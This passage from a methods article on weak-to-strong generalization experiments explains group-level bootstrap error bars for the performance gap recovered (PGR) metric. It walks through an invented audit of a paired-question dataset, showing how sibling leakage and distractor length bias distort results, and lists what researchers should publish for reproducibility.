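Both students have the same overall PGR, but their PGRs differ when computed from the average of the two groups' scores. On misleading items alone, the student that ignores the clue would have a PGR of 90%, which is too high because the supervisor scores so low on those items.

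Computing separate scores requires the experimenter to know the clue in advance, and the smaller groups give wider error bars. It also leaves the training data unchanged. To address the problem in training, Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student, after the usual weak-to-strong training, on the items where it is most confident.

### Resampling whole groups

Sibling items are not independent, so an error bar calculated as if they were is usually too narrow. Shared passages can make this worse, because a model that misreads one may get every question about it wrong.

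Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error on existing benchmarks grows after accounting for groups of related questions. On DROP, which has many questions per passage, it tripled, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it grew by only a tenth.

Accuracy has a formula for this, but PGR is a ratio of differences between three models, so resampling is simpler:

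1. Make a table with one row per test item, containing its group number and whether the supervisor, student and ceiling each got it right.
2. If there are $G$ groups, draw $G$ of them at random with replacement. A group drawn twice counts twice, with all its items.
3. Calculate the three accuracies and the PGR from the drawn items.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the uncertainty range.

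All three models must use the same draw, so that the effect of questions that are hard for all of them largely cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from another. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way for ordinary scores.

Some draws may produce a gap near or below zero, which makes the PGR absurd. Deleting those draws would hide the problem. If more than a few percent of draws are like this, the gap is too small for PGR and the paper should report the three accuracies instead.

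Statistical models are an alternative. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives each passage its own random effect, but assumes that questions are equally similar within every passage. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas fail on small test sets, even with a correction for groups, and suggests a Bayesian model instead. Resampling is also unreliable with only a few dozen groups.

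None of these ranges includes variation from training or from the choice of distractors. Measuring that requires new training runs.

### An invented dataset from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 training questions, two about each of 1,000 passages, and 500 test questions about 250 other passages. For a question about why some volcanoes explode, the correct answer is "thick magma traps gas until the pressure bursts out", and the distractors are "cold air", "heavy rain" and "the weight of snow on the summit cracks the rock".

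An experimenter pairs each question with its correct answer and a random distractor, then divides the 4,000 training items between the halves at random. The audit gives these results:

| Check | Original | After both repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in the weak half, strong half and test set | 50.3%, 49.7%, 50% | 50% in each |
| Strong-half items with a sibling in the weak half | 1,750 of 2,000 | 0 |
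| Passages shared with the test set | 0 | 0 |
| Length-only classifier | 62% | 52% |
| Answer-only classifier | 63% | 53% |
| Question-only classifier, test set | 50% | 50% |
| Question-only classifier, strong half | 40% | 50% |
| Weak-label accuracy on the strong half | 64% | 62% |
| Supervisor's test accuracy | 70% | 62% |

The class shares look fine, but the split has separated most siblings. The question-only score of 40% and the inaccurate weak labels suggest that the supervisor memorized each question's label and repeated it for the opposite answer. Length also strongly predicts the label.

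The experimenter first assigns whole passages to each half and retrains the models. The experimenter then replaces each random distractor, including those in the test set, with the one closest in length to the correct answer. The distractor for the volcano question is now always the answer about snow.

| Version | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 76% | 88% | 33% | 13% to 53% |
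| Passages kept together | 70% | 79% | 88% | 50% | 31% to 69% |
| Distractors also matched on length | 62% | 76% | 85% | 61% | 46% to 76% |

The student has the same accuracy in the first and last versions, but its PGR nearly doubles. Keeping passages together gave the student better labels. Matching the lengths then lowered the supervisor's accuracy by 8 points and the other two models' by only 3, because the supervisor had depended on length the most.

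The ranges come from resampling the 250 test passages. Resampling single items would have given a range of 49% to 73% for the last version, which is too narrow. All three versions use the same test passages, so the experimenter can compare two versions by resampling the same passages for both and calculating a range for the difference in PGR. This is better than checking whether the separate ranges overlap.

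### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the converted dataset itself, with an identifier, a group number and a part for every item. If the license forbids that, a list of the original question identifiers and chosen answers is enough to rebuild it. The paper should also give:

- the source dataset's version and official split, and the number of items, questions and groups in each part
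- the exact text template, the meaning of label 1, and whether items include a passage
- the rules for choosing distractors, balancing classes, removing duplicates and filtering by length, in the order the code applies them
- which part of the data trained the ceiling, and which labels decided when training stopped
- the random seeds, and whether each one changes the items, the split or only the training
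- the audit scores, including weak-label accuracy on the strong half
- the accuracies of all three models, and their predictions for each test item

With the predictions and group numbers, a reader can recalculate PGR, resample the groups or look for a clue that the original researchers missed.

Namjoo and colleagues published their pair identifiers, predictions, seeds and package versions, along with a script that regenerates the cleaned dataset exactly. Ovcharov's filtering program did not save how often Haiku solved each item, and it took its seeds from a Python function whose output changes between runs. Nobody can repeat that selection exactly, but other researchers can use the same dataset because Ovcharov released the full list of accepted items.
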